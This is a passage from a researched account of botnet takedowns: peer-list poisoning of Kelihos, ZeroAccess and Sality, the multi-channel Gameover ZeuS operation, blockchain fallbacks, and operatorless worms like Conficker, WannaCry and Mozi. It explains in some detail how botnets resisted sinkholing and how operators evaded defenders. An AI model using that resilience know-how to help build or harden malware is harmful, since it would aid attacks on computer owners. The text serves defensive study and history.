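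Microsoft closed the botnet's fallback channel by having its domains removed from the registry. Each version of the malware contained a domain name that led to an infected machine, where a bot that had lost all its peers could get a new list. Kaspersky had monitored the botnet for seven months without seeing any attempt to use these domains, because the bot it was watching could always reach at least one peer. Removing them was still a sensible precaution, since the bots would have turned to them if the sinkhole had failed.

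Microsoft also sued a domain company and its owner over subdomains used to control the botnet. This was the first botnet case in which Microsoft named a defendant, but the lawsuit did not stop the botnet's operator.

A new version of Kelihos appeared within months. Microsoft rejected reports that the old botnet had come back, and said someone was using updated malware to build a new one. On 21 March 2012, Kaspersky, CrowdStrike, Dell SecureWorks and the volunteer security researchers of the Honeynet Project poisoned the new botnet's peer lists. This time they prepared sinkhole machines around the world and started them all at the same time.

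Kaspersky counted more than 116,000 bots after six days. Secureworks' *Kelihos Botnet Detection and Threat Analysis* (2012) gives 118,000, based on the bots' own identifiers, and Seifert's *Kelihos.B/Hlux.B botnet takedown* (2012) gives more than 129,000. The totals may differ because more infected computers checked in as the days passed. By any of these counts, this botnet was more than twice the size of the one defenders had captured six months earlier.

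The operators noticed within hours. They stopped sending spam and released a new version of their bot, but it came too late. Tillmann Werner, a CrowdStrike researcher who worked on the operation, told Dark Reading's *Deja Vu* that only an update within 10 to 15 minutes could have prevented the takeover. The bots took about that long to contact their peers once.

Seifert reports that the operators abandoned their command servers two days after the operation. By the following week, according to Secureworks, they had bought new infections and set up a third version, Kelihos.C. They could do this quickly because there was already a market in which affiliates install malware for a fee. The new version was nearly identical to the old one but used different encryption, so the captured bots couldn't communicate with it.

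Researchers disagreed about whether the takedown had worked. Some told eWeek that Kelihos.B was still running, because the same criminals were adding new machines to it and could recover the captured ones through a worm that spread on Facebook. Secureworks replied that this worm could not update Kelihos or install a new version. If Secureworks was right, the defenders kept the machines they had captured. But the critics were right that the operators were active again, which probably mattered more to the people receiving the spam.

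### A third sinkholing, on stage

In February 2013, Werner poisoned the third version live at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event. Infosecurity Magazine (2013) described red dots appearing on a screen as bots began to contact his server. He also sent the bots a list of known Kelihos servers to never contact.

Trustwave, a security company that monitored spam, saw only a slight dip in Kelihos spam that day. The volume then rose far above its earlier level, and the company concluded that somebody had obtained many more bots. The takedown looked like a success in the sinkhole data but was hardly noticeable in the spam volume.

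CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* counts four successful takeovers by peer-list poisoning. After each of the first three, the operator bought new infections and rebuilt the botnet from scratch. The last generation appeared in summer 2013 and ran for almost four years.

To keep defenders out, the malware's author added layers of encryption and scrambling to the bots' messages and let the operator send the bots a blacklist of suspicious addresses. One such list from March 2017 had 1,403 entries. The bots could also now store 3,000 addresses and exchange 500 at a time. These changes made the botnet harder to study, but the bots still merged their lists with whatever a peer sent them. This left the lists open to poisoning, and CrowdStrike calls it a fatal weakness.

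### The arrest of Pyotr Levashov

The operator was a Russian named Pyotr Levashov, who advertised his spam service on criminal forums as Peter Severa. His price was $200 to $500 per million emails. American prosecutors had charged him in 2009 with running Storm, but they dropped that case in 2014 because they could not arrest him. CrowdStrike also considers him the main figure behind Waledac, so he apparently ran three successive peer-to-peer botnets over a decade.

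Investigators identified Levashov through the part of Kelihos that was still centralized. Police in other countries monitored two servers behind the botnet and shared the data with the FBI. Somebody had used one of the servers thousands of times to log into a personal email account, which Peterson linked to Levashov through records from Apple and other companies. The peer network hid these servers from the bots' victims, but once the police had access, they could see what Levashov did on them.

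Levashov was arrested in Spain in April 2017 while travelling outside Russia. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes the arrest as the first step and the attack on the peer lists as the next. The FBI began blocking the fallback domains on 8 April, according to the IELR Blog (2017). CrowdStrike, which helped with the operation, soon saw 50,541 infections contacting the sinkhole.

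The FBI had asked a federal court in Alaska for a warrant. Peterson's application relied on a recently amended rule of criminal procedure that lets a single judge authorise such an operation when the affected computers are in five or more judicial districts. Peterson asked for permission to send the bots new peer lists, job messages and lists of addresses to block. The blocking lists were apparently the feature the malware's author had added to shut out researchers.

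Under the application, the FBI could record the bots' internet addresses, but it would not read anything on the infected computers and would change them only by restricting their contact with the botnet. The FBI did not ask to remove the malware. A Justice Department official told reporters that nobody had entered the computers to take information, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ moves to topple Kelihos, one of the world’s largest botnets*. The FBI filed further warrant applications for the operation in June and July 2017, which shows that maintaining a sinkhole can require legal as well as technical work.

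Unlike the three previous sinkholings, the arrest kept Kelihos from coming back, because it removed Levashov, who bought the replacement bots. He had ten to twenty affiliates infecting computers at any one time and paid them for every thousand infections. Replacing a lost botnet took money and perhaps a week's work. CrowdStrike believes that someone else wrote the malware, so another Kelihos could probably still have been built after his arrest, but the botnet was still inactive when the company reviewed its history more than a year later. By then, Levashov had pleaded guilty.

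This is good evidence that the operator was the chokepoint, although four operations are a small sample and the last one combined an arrest with a sinkholing. The arrest alone would have left tens of thousands of bots waiting for orders, and anyone who obtained the signing keys and access to the command servers might have taken control of those bots. The sinkholing prevented that, and the arrest stopped Levashov from starting again.

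Neither measure did much to reduce the demand for spam. CrowdStrike saw the same kinds of advertising and stock fraud move to other botnets, and three days after the arrest, a competitor of Levashov's reminded forum users of his own service.

### Overwriting a ZeroAccess list

ZeroAccess had no fallback channel, and its bots kept the 256 most recent entries in their peer lists. Each entry had a timestamp, and bots rejected timestamps in the future. The second version of the malware also accepted unrequested peer lists. Rossow and colleagues describe poisoning it as "almost trivial".

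In this example, the peer list holds four entries instead of 256, and a bot starts with four genuine peers, A to D. At 12:00 it receives a message with the address of a sinkhole, S, and three addresses where no bot will answer, x1 to x3.

```
Old list        Message         New list
A   11:58       S    12:00      S    12:00
B   11:55       x1   12:00      x1   12:00
C   11:51       x2   12:00      x2   12:00
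D   11:40       x3   12:00      x3   12:00
```

The bot merges the two lists, sorts the eight entries by time and keeps the newest four. This removes all the genuine peers, so the bot meets both conditions for a sinkholed botnet. Replacing a real list of 256 entries would take at least 16 messages, at 16 entries per message.

The result may not last, however. If a genuine peer, E, announces itself at 12:01, its entry is newer than all the others and replaces one of them. The bot's list then includes a routable peer again, and may no longer include S. ZeroAccess bots announced themselves constantly, so entries typically lasted only a few seconds, and a defender had to keep sending announcements throughout the operation.

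Bots behind home routers were harder to direct to the sinkhole but easier to keep there. They couldn't receive the defenders' announcements, so they learned about the sinkhole only from routable bots. But they couldn't receive announcements from genuine peers either, so once the sinkhole was the only peer left on such a bot's list, the bot would get only the addresses the defenders chose to give it.

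### Symantec's race against an update

Symantec began studying how to sinkhole ZeroAccess in March 2013 and tested a plan in its laboratory from April to June. *Working Together* (Grasso and Neville, 2015) shows that a poisoned peer list was meant to contain two sinkhole addresses, with the remaining places filled by addresses that a computer uses to refer to itself. A bot that tried those addresses would contact only itself.

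On 29 June the operators began distributing an update that fixed the weaknesses. It removed the type of message that Symantec planned to use to announce its sinkholes. It also gave each bot a second peer list with room for about 16 million addresses, so replacing 256 entries would no longer isolate a bot.

Symantec (2013) suspected that a research report published in May had prompted the update, since it discussed the same weakness. The comparison by Rossow and colleagues appeared that month and fits the description. They had considered the risk of helping operators and said they presented their results in a form operators couldn't directly use to strengthen their botnets. The timing supports Symantec's suspicion, but the operators could have found the flaw themselves.

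Symantec had planned to act with law enforcement, according to Dark Reading's *Symantec Sinkholes Chunk Of Massive Click-Fraud Botnet*, but the update left no time. In mid-July, the company began sinkholing the bots that had not received the new code. In its tests, the sinkhole captured a newly infected computer after an average of only five minutes of contact with other bots.

Symantec announced that it had detached more than half a million bots. Grasso and Neville's daily figures for the following week are slightly lower, averaging about 460,000 bots in the sinkhole and peaking at 495,610. This was 58.7 percent of the network that Symantec attacked, so about two fifths of even the vulnerable bots remained in contact with the operators.

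Symantec estimated that ZeroAccess had 1.9 million bots in total, so the operators kept about three quarters of them after losing half a million. The update had left only about 900,000 bots open to attack. A few weeks earlier, the same method could have reached almost the whole botnet.

### Microsoft and the click-fraud servers

The remaining bots were still profitable. In Symantec's tests, each bot generated about 1,000 false clicks on advertisements a day, and the company estimated that the whole botnet could earn tens of millions of dollars a year. The bots needed instructions about which advertisements to click, and they got these from ordinary servers.

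In December 2013 Microsoft and Europol, the European Union's police agency, acted against 18 of these servers. Police in Germany, Latvia, Switzerland and the Netherlands took part. In the United States, Microsoft sued eight unidentified people to block traffic between the servers and infected American computers. The peer network kept working normally, as Krebs on Security noted in *Europol, Microsoft Kneecap Click-Fraud Botnet* (2013). Brett Stone-Gross, who had studied the botnet at Dell SecureWorks, warned that the operators could easily use the peer network to send out a new click-fraud program.

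The operators did so almost at once. On the night of 5 December they sent the bots a new configuration file, which briefly restarted the click fraud. By the next morning the servers were down again. The operators then sent another update containing the words "WHITE FLAG".

Krebs on Security took this as a possible sign that the operators didn't plan to revive the fraud yet. They still could have, because about two million computers remained infected and could receive updates from one another.

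It is unclear why the operators stopped while they still controlled the network. One possible reason is that the action threatened the people who paid them, who may have been much harder to replace than servers, which the operators could replace in a night. Advertising partners who had been passing on fake clicks would suddenly have had none to pass on, and Krebs on Security expected Microsoft to identify them by this drop in traffic.

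Microsoft attacked the botnet's business rather than the connections between bots, which had been Symantec's only target. Its operation captured no bots through the peer network, but it stopped the fraud across the whole botnet, at least for a while. That result depended on the operators deciding to give up, whereas a sinkholed bot stays out of their reach whatever they decide.

### Sality's reputation scheme

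Poisoning the peer lists was quick in Kelihos and ZeroAccess because new entries pushed out old ones. Sality's bots scored their peers, and a new entry could replace only one with a low score. Rossow and colleagues could still complete the first step because their sinkholes had high scores and routable bots recommended them to many non-routable bots.

The second step was the obstacle, because the genuine peers stayed in the lists alongside the sinkholes. The researchers found a flaw that let them invalidate even trusted entries, but it worked only on routable bots. They found no way to remove trusted peers from the lists of non-routable bots, which made up most of the botnet. They could meet the first condition of the formal goal for many bots, but not the second.

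The third step still mattered for Sality, which had no fallback channel. Sality's main purpose was to download other malware, and any of those programs could have given the operator another way back to the bots. Rossow and colleagues therefore advised defenders to check everything such a botnet has already installed before attacking its peer lists.

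## Closing every fallback channel at once: Gameover ZeuS

Kelihos bots stayed away from their fallback domains as long as a sinkhole kept answering them. Gameover ZeuS, the peer-to-peer version of the Zeus password stealer, was harder to keep control of because its bots contacted their fallback domains at least once a week, even when their peers were working normally. Defenders who poisoned only the peer lists could have lost the bots again within days. So in Operation Tovar, in late May 2014, authorities from more than ten countries attacked all the botnet's channels at nearly the same time, with help from security companies and university researchers.

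The botnet was unusually harmful for its size. In *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (2014), the FBI agent put losses in the United States alone at more than $100 million. The operators stole banking passwords and used them to wire money out of company accounts, once taking $6.9 million in a single transfer. They also altered hospital payrolls so that wages went to people they had recruited to pass the money on. From late 2011, according to Stone-Gross, they flooded banks' websites with traffic during large thefts, partly so that the victims couldn't log in and notice.

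### Peers, proxies and back-end servers

Bots in the peer network passed on the operators' files and one another's addresses. Each bot could store 150 addresses and gave out up to ten per request. The operators sent out new configuration files daily and new versions of the malware weekly, according to *Gameover Zeus*, a talk by three participants in the takedown (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015).

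Stolen passwords took a different route, through several thousand bots that the operators had promoted to proxies. The operators apparently favoured machines that had been in the botnet for a long time and were often online. An ordinary bot sent its stolen data to a proxy and received commands through it. The proxies forwarded the data to relay servers that the operators rented, which hid the back-end servers where the data ended up.

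This design had already survived one large seizure. In March 2012 Microsoft obtained a court order against 147 domains and some servers used for Zeus and two other kinds of banking malware. Stone-Gross found that the action had no effect on the peer-to-peer version.

| Channel | What the bots used it for | How defenders closed it | Whose help they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer network | software updates, configuration files, addresses of other bots | replaced the entries in peer lists with sinkholes | nobody's, technically |
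| Proxies | sending stolen data, receiving commands | put their own machines in the proxy lists and made the bots switch | internet providers |
| Generated domains | getting a new peer list | redirected or blocked the names | domain registries, internet providers, a court |
| Back-end servers | none directly, since the proxies and relays came first | seized them | police in several countries |

Gameover still had a centre, although it was several steps away from any infected computer. The operators controlled the peer network with a program that used a private signing key, and monitored it with special versions of the bot that helped them find faults. A server in Britain held a ledger of hundreds of fraudulent transfers and a help-desk system where members of the group reported problems with the botnet. Peterson concluded from the server's records that a few administrators held a disproportionate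 share of the power.

### What the earlier attempts missed

Defenders had been trying to poison Gameover's peer lists for at least two years. Stone-Gross crawled the network between April and July 2012 and found two groups of researchers already inserting fake peers.

A week after the takeover, Krebs on Security (2014) interviewed two of its planners without naming them. One admitted that they hadn't fully understood the botnet during earlier attacks and hadn't known about the proxies at the time of the first. Each bot kept its proxies in a separate list from its peers, so it could lose every genuine peer and still send out passwords and receive commands. Poisoning the peer lists stopped updates from spreading but didn't stop the theft.

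The operators also learned from each attempt. Peterson told the court that they could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours and had done so many times in response to sinkholing or published research. The Shadowserver Foundation, which ran part of the defenders' infrastructure, lists automatic blacklisting and protection against poisoning among the botnet's features.

The same participant said that some of these changes were clear overreactions that added features the researchers could later use against the operators. He wouldn't say which features. He thought that criminals building a network to steal had too little time to study the research on making it resilient, whereas his side had studied this botnet for two and a half years. He was on the winning side and had some reason to see it that way, but the missed proxies suggest that the defenders also needed several tries to understand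 the system.

They kept the final plan secret. The public version of Peterson's declaration omits the steps against the peer lists and the proxies, because the government feared that describing them would help other criminals write tougher malware. This was a reasonable precaution, because the year before, an update to ZeroAccess had removed the weakness Symantec planned to use against it.

### A thousand domain names a week

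Gameover's fallback was a domain generation algorithm, code that computes a changing list of domain names where bots look for their operator. It produced 1,000 names a week, each a long string of letters followed by .com, .net, .org, .biz, .info or .ru. The operators could leave the names unregistered until they needed one, then register it and wait for the bots to connect.

A newly installed bot first tried the peer addresses built into its software, and moved on to the generated names if it couldn't reach any of them. An established bot went through the names at least weekly, and also whenever it had fewer than 25 peers or couldn't find new ones. Any server that answered under one of the names could give the bot a peer list, which the bot added to its own. (The accounts differ on details. Stone-Gross described 1,000 names a day in 2012, so the operators may have changed the code, and one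 of the participants remembered the bots checking about twice a week.)

The operators had already used this route when a faulty version of the malware left bots unable to update through the peer network. They registered a few of the names and relied on those alone for a while. This showed that they could recover the botnet the same way if defenders captured only the peer lists.

Like Storm's search keys, the names depended on the date, so they were predictable. The researchers reimplemented the algorithm and calculated which names the bots would look for in the coming weeks.

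What defenders then did with the names mattered too, because of how the bots searched. According to Peterson, a bot started at a random place in the list and tried one name after another until it got an answer. Suppose the operators managed to register one of the N = 1,000 names. If defenders simply blocked the other 999, nothing else would answer, and every bot that searched the list would eventually reach the operators. If defenders pointed the 999 names at a server that answered, a bot would stop at the first name it tried. It would reach the operators only if it happened to start on their name, with probability

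P = 1/N = 0.001

Peterson estimated that about 250,000 bots were active at any time, so roughly 250 of them would get through in each round. If the g names just before the operators' name didn't answer, bots that started on any of those would reach the operators as well, and the probability would rise to

P = (g + 1)/N

Redirecting the names was therefore much safer than blocking them. If the defenders missed one name, they would lose a few hundred bots with redirection, but nearly all of them with blocking. Even a few hundred could matter, because the operators could give those bots genuine peers again.

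### The names ending in .ru

A registry is the organisation that keeps the official record of all domain names with a given ending. American registries controlled five of Gameover's six endings, and an American court could order them to redirect the names. Sandee and colleagues report that some registries volunteered and others required the court order.

The sixth ending, .ru, belongs to Russia. The US government asked the court to order the largest American internet providers to block their customers' requests for the botnet's .ru names. This covered only part of the botnet because about three quarters of the infected computers were outside the United States. A bot in Germany or India could still have reached a .ru name if the operators had registered one.

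To close that gap, the defenders needed cooperation they couldn't compel. One participant told Krebs on Security that .ru was "always a challenge" but that it had helped that the people who run the domain name system know each other. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes two lists of names, one for .ru and one for the other endings, and reports that defenders sinkholed both. The court papers describe the .ru names as blocked, so it is unclear whether bots that tried them reached a sinkhole or got no answer.

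The government then asked ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, to help block the .ru names. The US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015) records that this blocking was in place and that internet providers no longer had to block the names themselves. This change probably dates from the injunction's first amendment, in late July 2014.

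Keeping control of the domain names took continuing work, because the algorithm generated 1,000 a week and the bots would keep trying to contact them as long as the malware was running. The court amended its injunction four times in fifteen months, and in August 2015 it was still ordering registries to redirect Gameover's names.

### Ransomware that needed its server

The operators also used Gameover to install CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted the files on a computer and demanded a ransom for the key, sometimes $750 or more. By Peterson's count, it had infected more than 230,000 computers in less than a year. CryptoLocker had no peer network. It tried addresses built into its code, then its own list of 1,000 domain names generated each day.

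In tests, CryptoLocker didn't encrypt anything until it had reached one of its servers. Blocking the domain names and seizing the servers therefore prevented encryption even on computers that already had the program. A Gameover bot cut off from its operators could do more, because it still had its configuration and the software for intercepting passwords, but it could no longer deliver what it collected.

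The blocking meant that victims whose files CryptoLocker had already encrypted could no longer pay for the key. Peterson expected this to affect few people, because the program gave victims 72 hours to pay and most who intended to would do so within that time. The government accepted the harm to those few to protect everyone the program had not yet reached.

### Moving the bots to new peers and proxies

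In an example from Sandee and colleagues, a bot's peer list had ten genuine bots before the attack and two entries, both sinkholes, afterwards. CrowdStrike, which took part, says that the bots passed the defenders' list to one another and that the list kept the operators from introducing new peers. The operators signed their configuration files and software, but apparently not the peer lists, so command signing didn't prevent the defenders from replacing them.

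Defenders had to do more than give the bots a false list of proxies. Each bot kept an ordered list of up to 20 proxies and regularly checked whether they still worked, but it switched only if its current proxy, or the back end behind it, became unreachable. A defender's machine further down the list would have received nothing as long as the genuine proxy was running. Sandee and colleagues say that forcing the switch required help from internet providers. The server seizures probably helped too, because a proxy with no back end would also have failed the bots' check.

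The method the defenders used to get false entries into the proxy lists remains secret. Stone-Gross had reported in 2012 that the operators signed the messages that appointed proxies to prevent poisoning. The defenders must have found a way around the signature or a message it didn't cover.

### Court orders and one weekend

The steps depended on one another, so their order and timing mattered. Peterson warned the court that the operators could defeat the plan quickly and easily if they heard of it, for example by moving their servers or changing how the bots communicated. The government therefore filed its case under seal and without notifying the defendants.

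Leslie Caldwell, who headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, described the sequence of events in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*. On 7 May, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. On 19 May, prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained sealed charges against the man they considered the leader. On 28 May, a civil court there issued the orders on the domains and authorised a substitute server for the infected computers to report to. Early on Friday 30 May, police began seizing servers in Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Ukraine and Britain.

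Caldwell said that seizures alone wouldn't have been enough, because criminals can quickly set up new servers elsewhere. While police seized the old servers, teams in the United States and at Europol in The Hague redirected the bots. According to CrowdStrike, the seizures were meant to keep the operators from regaining control during the first few hours. Sandee and colleagues report that the operators' hosting company took two business days to supply a new address. An address ordered on that Friday would have arrived on Tuesday, though the choice of day may have been a coincidence.

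The government obtained the civil orders under American laws that let it ask a court to stop ongoing fraud and illegal interception of communications. The orders allowed it to record the technical details of each connection, such as the bot's internet address, so that it could notify victims. They did not allow it to collect the content of any communications.

Accounts differ on whether the operators resisted, but any resistance failed. Caldwell said they attempted countermeasures in real time over the weekend. The participant who spoke to Krebs on Security was surprised that they didn't fight back. Neither gave details, but Caldwell may have meant attempts to restore servers, while the participant may have been thinking of an attack on the sinkholes.

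The defenders could not easily tell when the takeover was complete. According to the same participant, no single observer could see the whole botnet, so they watched for changes and treated the result as stable once they had seen none for some time.

### The number of bots before and after

The available counts measure different things. The last two figures in the table come from the Justice Department, as reported in *DOJ*, an article in the trade publication CRN.

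| Time in 2014 | Computers | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the operation | 500,000 to 1 million | all infected computers, estimated | Peterson |
| before the operation | about 250,000 | infected computers active at any one time | Peterson |
| 2 June | more than 300,000 | computers freed over the weekend | Caldwell |
| 4 June | more than 2 million | infected computers "quarantined" | CrowdStrike |
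| early June | 200,407 | computers with the malware | CRN |
| 7 July | 137,863 | computers with the malware | CRN |

CrowdStrike's figure is the outlier, at twice the highest estimate the FBI gave the court. The company counted identifiers and internet addresses, removed duplicates and called the result a lower bound, but it also warned that researchers' measuring tools and injected traffic had cluttered the data. The other figures are safer to rely on. They fit together reasonably well, because more than 250,000 different computers would have come online over a weekend.

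Most of the computers that defenders freed from the operators' control still had the malware. The number of infected computers fell by 31 percent in about a month as internet providers and owners cleaned them. But in July the Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. By Peterson's estimate, the operators had gone from about 250,000 active bots to almost none.

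The government was reporting on its own operation, and most of the companies that confirmed the result had taken part in it. The best independent evidence is that the operators started again with new malware and newly infected machines, which they would have had little reason to do if they could still reach the old ones.

### The leader and the new version

American prosecutors named the leader as Evgeniy Bogachev, who lived in Anapa, Russia. The FBI had obtained a copy of the British server and compared its logs with the records of an online account in Bogachev's name. The same internet addresses appeared thousands of times in both. Investigators found Levashov, the operator of Kelihos, in much the same way.

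According to Fox-IT's *The Background of GameOver ZeuS* (2015), the United States asked Russia to act against Bogachev and offered $3 million for information leading to his capture, but he was still free a year later. Others could also run the botnet. The government's civil case named four other defendants only by nickname, and Sandee and colleagues describe a group with two leaders, support staff and more than 20 affiliates.

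On 10 July 2014, six weeks after the takeover, Dell SecureWorks saw spam carrying a modified version of Gameover. The messages came from Cutwail, the rented spam botnet that had spread the original. Cutwail had sent almost no spam immediately after the takeover. The new version had no peer network. Its bots found their servers only through generated domains, now 1,000 a day, ending in .com, .net, .biz and .org.

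The former fallback was now the main channel, which made the new botnet easy to observe. Dell SecureWorks worked out the algorithm and sinkholed one of the names, and within twelve hours 177 infected computers had contacted it. That isn't a full count, since other bots may have found a working server before they reached that name, but it is tiny compared with the old botnet. The operators hadn't made the new version peer-to-peer, but they had made some effort to protect it. The bots encrypted their messages so that only the operators could read them, and the operators hid the servers behind another group's network of infected machines.

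### A prediction that was half right

Many people expected the disruption to be brief. Police and security companies told users they might have as little as two weeks to clean their computers. Kaspersky (2014) forecast "Reactivation in a few weeks", mainly because up to a million computers were still infected, Cutwail could spread the malware again, the botnet's owners were at large, and the Zeus source code was circulating widely.

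Three of those reasons proved correct. The operators stayed free, had access to malware based on their old code, and hired Cutwail again. The forecast was right if it meant that Gameover malware would reappear within weeks.

The operators did not restore the old botnet. Kaspersky had expected them to start new command servers and recover at least part of it, because the computers were still infected, but the operators couldn't use computers they couldn't contact. Dell SecureWorks reported in July that the old peer network was still under the defenders' control. Looking back from August 2015, Sandee and colleagues wrote that Gameover's run ended in June 2014.

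Levashov, by contrast, rebuilt Kelihos as a peer-to-peer botnet after each of its first three takedowns. Gameover's operators had more money and a larger organisation, so lack of means probably doesn't explain why they went back to a simpler design. They may have decided that a complicated peer network wasn't worth rebuilding once defenders understood it. The charges and the seizure of their servers may also have made it harder to hold the group together. It isn't clear from the evidence which of these mattered most. Bogachev was never arrested, so Gameover shows that a takedown can last even when the botnet's leader stays free.

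### Fallbacks without a registry

Operation Tovar could close the fallback because every domain name is in some registry's records. That method still works against operators who use domain names, and authorities used it in 2026 against Aisuru and Sality. But operators can also publish their server's address in places where no registry keeps records.

Glassworm, the botnet aimed at software developers, used two such places along with Google Calendar and rented servers. One was a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and that anyone can add to for a fee. An operator can post an entry from an account named in the malware, and the bots look up the newest entry from that account. No company can delete the entry, and defenders can't post a newer one because that requires the operator's private key, just as signing a command does.

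The other was BitTorrent's distributed hash table. Polluting it with false entries might work, as it did in hiding Storm's entries in a similar table. But if the bots check a signature on what they retrieve, false entries can only make the real one harder to find and can't lead the bots to a sinkhole.

Defenders facing a botnet that reads entries from a blockchain have to target the services it relies on. The blockchain is public, so they can read a new entry as soon as the bots can. If the entry gives a server's address, they can ask the hosting company to shut that server down. The bots also have to read the blockchain through a computer that holds a copy, and if they use a company's access point, the company can refuse their requests. Neither measure works for long against an operator who keeps finding new hosts and access points.

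Defenders disrupted all four of Glassworm's channels at the same time, as in Operation Tovar. Google, which took part, could act directly against the calendar entries, and hosting companies against the servers. Blockchain entries can't be removed, so the defenders presumably went after the servers those entries led to or the bots' access to the blockchain.

Bots can be cut off for longer when they rely on generated domain names than when they rely on a blockchain. Gameover's operators could not use their generated names while the registries held them, and a court could renew its order for as long as the bots kept looking for them. But an operator who still has the key to a blockchain account can post a new address at any time, and every running bot that can reach the ledger will find it.

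## Malware that keeps running with nobody in command

A sinkholed bot mostly sits idle, waiting for orders. A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, can keep spreading without orders, which makes it the closest historical case to a self-directed agent. Conficker (2008), WannaCry (2017), Mozi (2019) and a version of PlugX (2020) are four worms that lost their operators or never needed one.

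A simple equation shows why such malware is hard to stop by cutting it off. Let I be the number of infected machines, b the number of new infections that each of them causes per week, and c the share of infected machines that drop out per week because someone cleans, replaces or unplugs them. Then

dI/dt = (b − c) I

The worm grows while it infects machines faster than it loses them, and shrinks when it loses them faster. Seizing a command server changes neither rate unless the worm needs that server to spread.

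### Conficker without its domains

Conficker infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched only weeks before the worm appeared in November 2008. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then, Conficker's creators had released a version that also spread through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer kept it out.

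Computers infected with Conficker tried to reach their operators through 250 generated domain names a day. In late January 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked each day's names in advance. Its blocking failed twice in March, and the operators used these gaps to move part of the botnet to a new version that generated 50,000 names a day and could also receive updates peer to peer. In April they used the new version to install a program that sold fake antivirus software, and close to a million people paid $50 to $100 for it. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that the last variant began removing itself in May 2009 but left its peer-to-peer network in place.

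The group kept the operators away from most of the botnet, and they eventually abandoned it. The infected machines went on infecting others. In most countries the number of infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the group started blocking domains, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. Asghari and colleagues then followed the decline in 62 countries through the sinkhole's logs, and found that it fitted an exponential curve:

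I(t) = H e^(−γ(t − t_P))

H is the number of infected machines at the peak, t_P is the time of the peak, and γ is the rate of decline per week. The median value of γ was 0.009, so the infected population shrank by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 percent, a year. At that rate it halves in about 77 weeks. The yearly decline was about 23 percent in the slower countries and over 50 percent in the fastest. In the notation of the first equation, γ is c − b, so the curve gives only the difference between the rates of cleaning and new infection. Six years after the worm appeared, nearly a million machines still had it.

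The Working Group held the domains but couldn't use them to remove the worm, because Conficker accepted only updates that its authors had signed. Somebody had to clean each computer separately. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres that passed infection reports to internet providers and helped owners clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections declined faster in these countries than in others (p = 0.54). They suggest that some providers ignored the reports because a botnet without an operator looked harmless.

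Leaving Conficker on infected computers was probably a mistake, even with nobody in command of it, because a computer with an old worm is often open to newer malware too. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, about 15 percent of the internet addresses that contacted the Gameover ZeuS sinkhole also contacted Conficker's. Changing addresses may inflate this figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent, far more than chance would produce.

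The Working Group saw its failure to clean the infected machines as its biggest failure. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reports that some members thought cleaning all of them may never have been realistic. The number of infections fell through a combination of people installing patches, running removal tools and buying new computers. Asghari and colleagues found that the cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP machines.

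### WannaCry and one unregistered name

The WannaCry worm spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing to spread to other computers without any action by the user. Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows two months earlier. Europol estimated that the worm hit about 200,000 computers in 150 countries within days.

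The worm spread without anyone directing it, so taking down a command server would not have stopped it. But each copy first tried to contact a web address at a long, meaningless domain name, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the name while examining the malware that afternoon. It was unregistered, so he bought it for about $11, intending to count infections. New copies that could reach the name then stopped before encrypting anything or spreading further.

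The reason for the check is uncertain. A common explanation is that the worm's developers added it to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer every request, so that the worm would quit when run in one. Whatever the reason, the check was a chokepoint that the developers had created themselves.

Registering the name didn't help people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted, or networks that blocked the name, where copies got no answer and carried on. Altered versions soon appeared that used other names or had no working check. Computers therefore still needed patching, and on 13 May Microsoft took the unusual step of publishing a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years before. Registering the name slowed the worm, which gave people more time to patch.

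### Mozi after the arrest of its authors

Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in September 2019 and infected routers, video recorders and other small devices. Its members exchanged messages through BitTorrent's distributed hash table. It also had no central server for its program file, because every infected device stored a copy and passed it to the next one. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) compared Mozi with a conventional botnet active at the same time. The conventional botnet's infection attempts pointed to seven download servers, while Mozi's pointed to 165,989.

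On 28 July 2021 the Chinese security company 360 Netlab wrote that police had used its information to arrest Mozi's author a few weeks earlier (Security Affairs reproduces the post). Mozi kept running for two more years, with infected devices finding new victims by themselves. Kelihos had depended on its operator, Levashov, to buy new infections, and his arrest ended it.

In August 2023, Mozi's activity suddenly dropped, in India on the 8th and in China on the 16th. The security company ESET reports on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, that its researchers found a probable cause on 27 September. Somebody had sent the bots a control message eight times, telling them to download an update. The update stopped the original program, replaced it on the device, and closed some of the ports through which others could get in. In Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*, ESET researcher Ivan Bešina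 describes the update as a stripped-down version of Mozi without the networking functions.

ESET thinks the sender could have been either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced the creators to cooperate. The main evidence is that the sender signed the message with the correct private key and that the update shares code with the original malware. The staggered timing in India and China also suggests a deliberate operation. However, the signature proves only that the sender had the key, and police who had arrested the author in 2021 could have obtained it then. That would fit the second explanation but wouldn't explain why they waited two years. Nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for the operation. ESET recovered the message seven weeks after the first drop, so the link between the message and the drop is only an inference, though a reasonable one.

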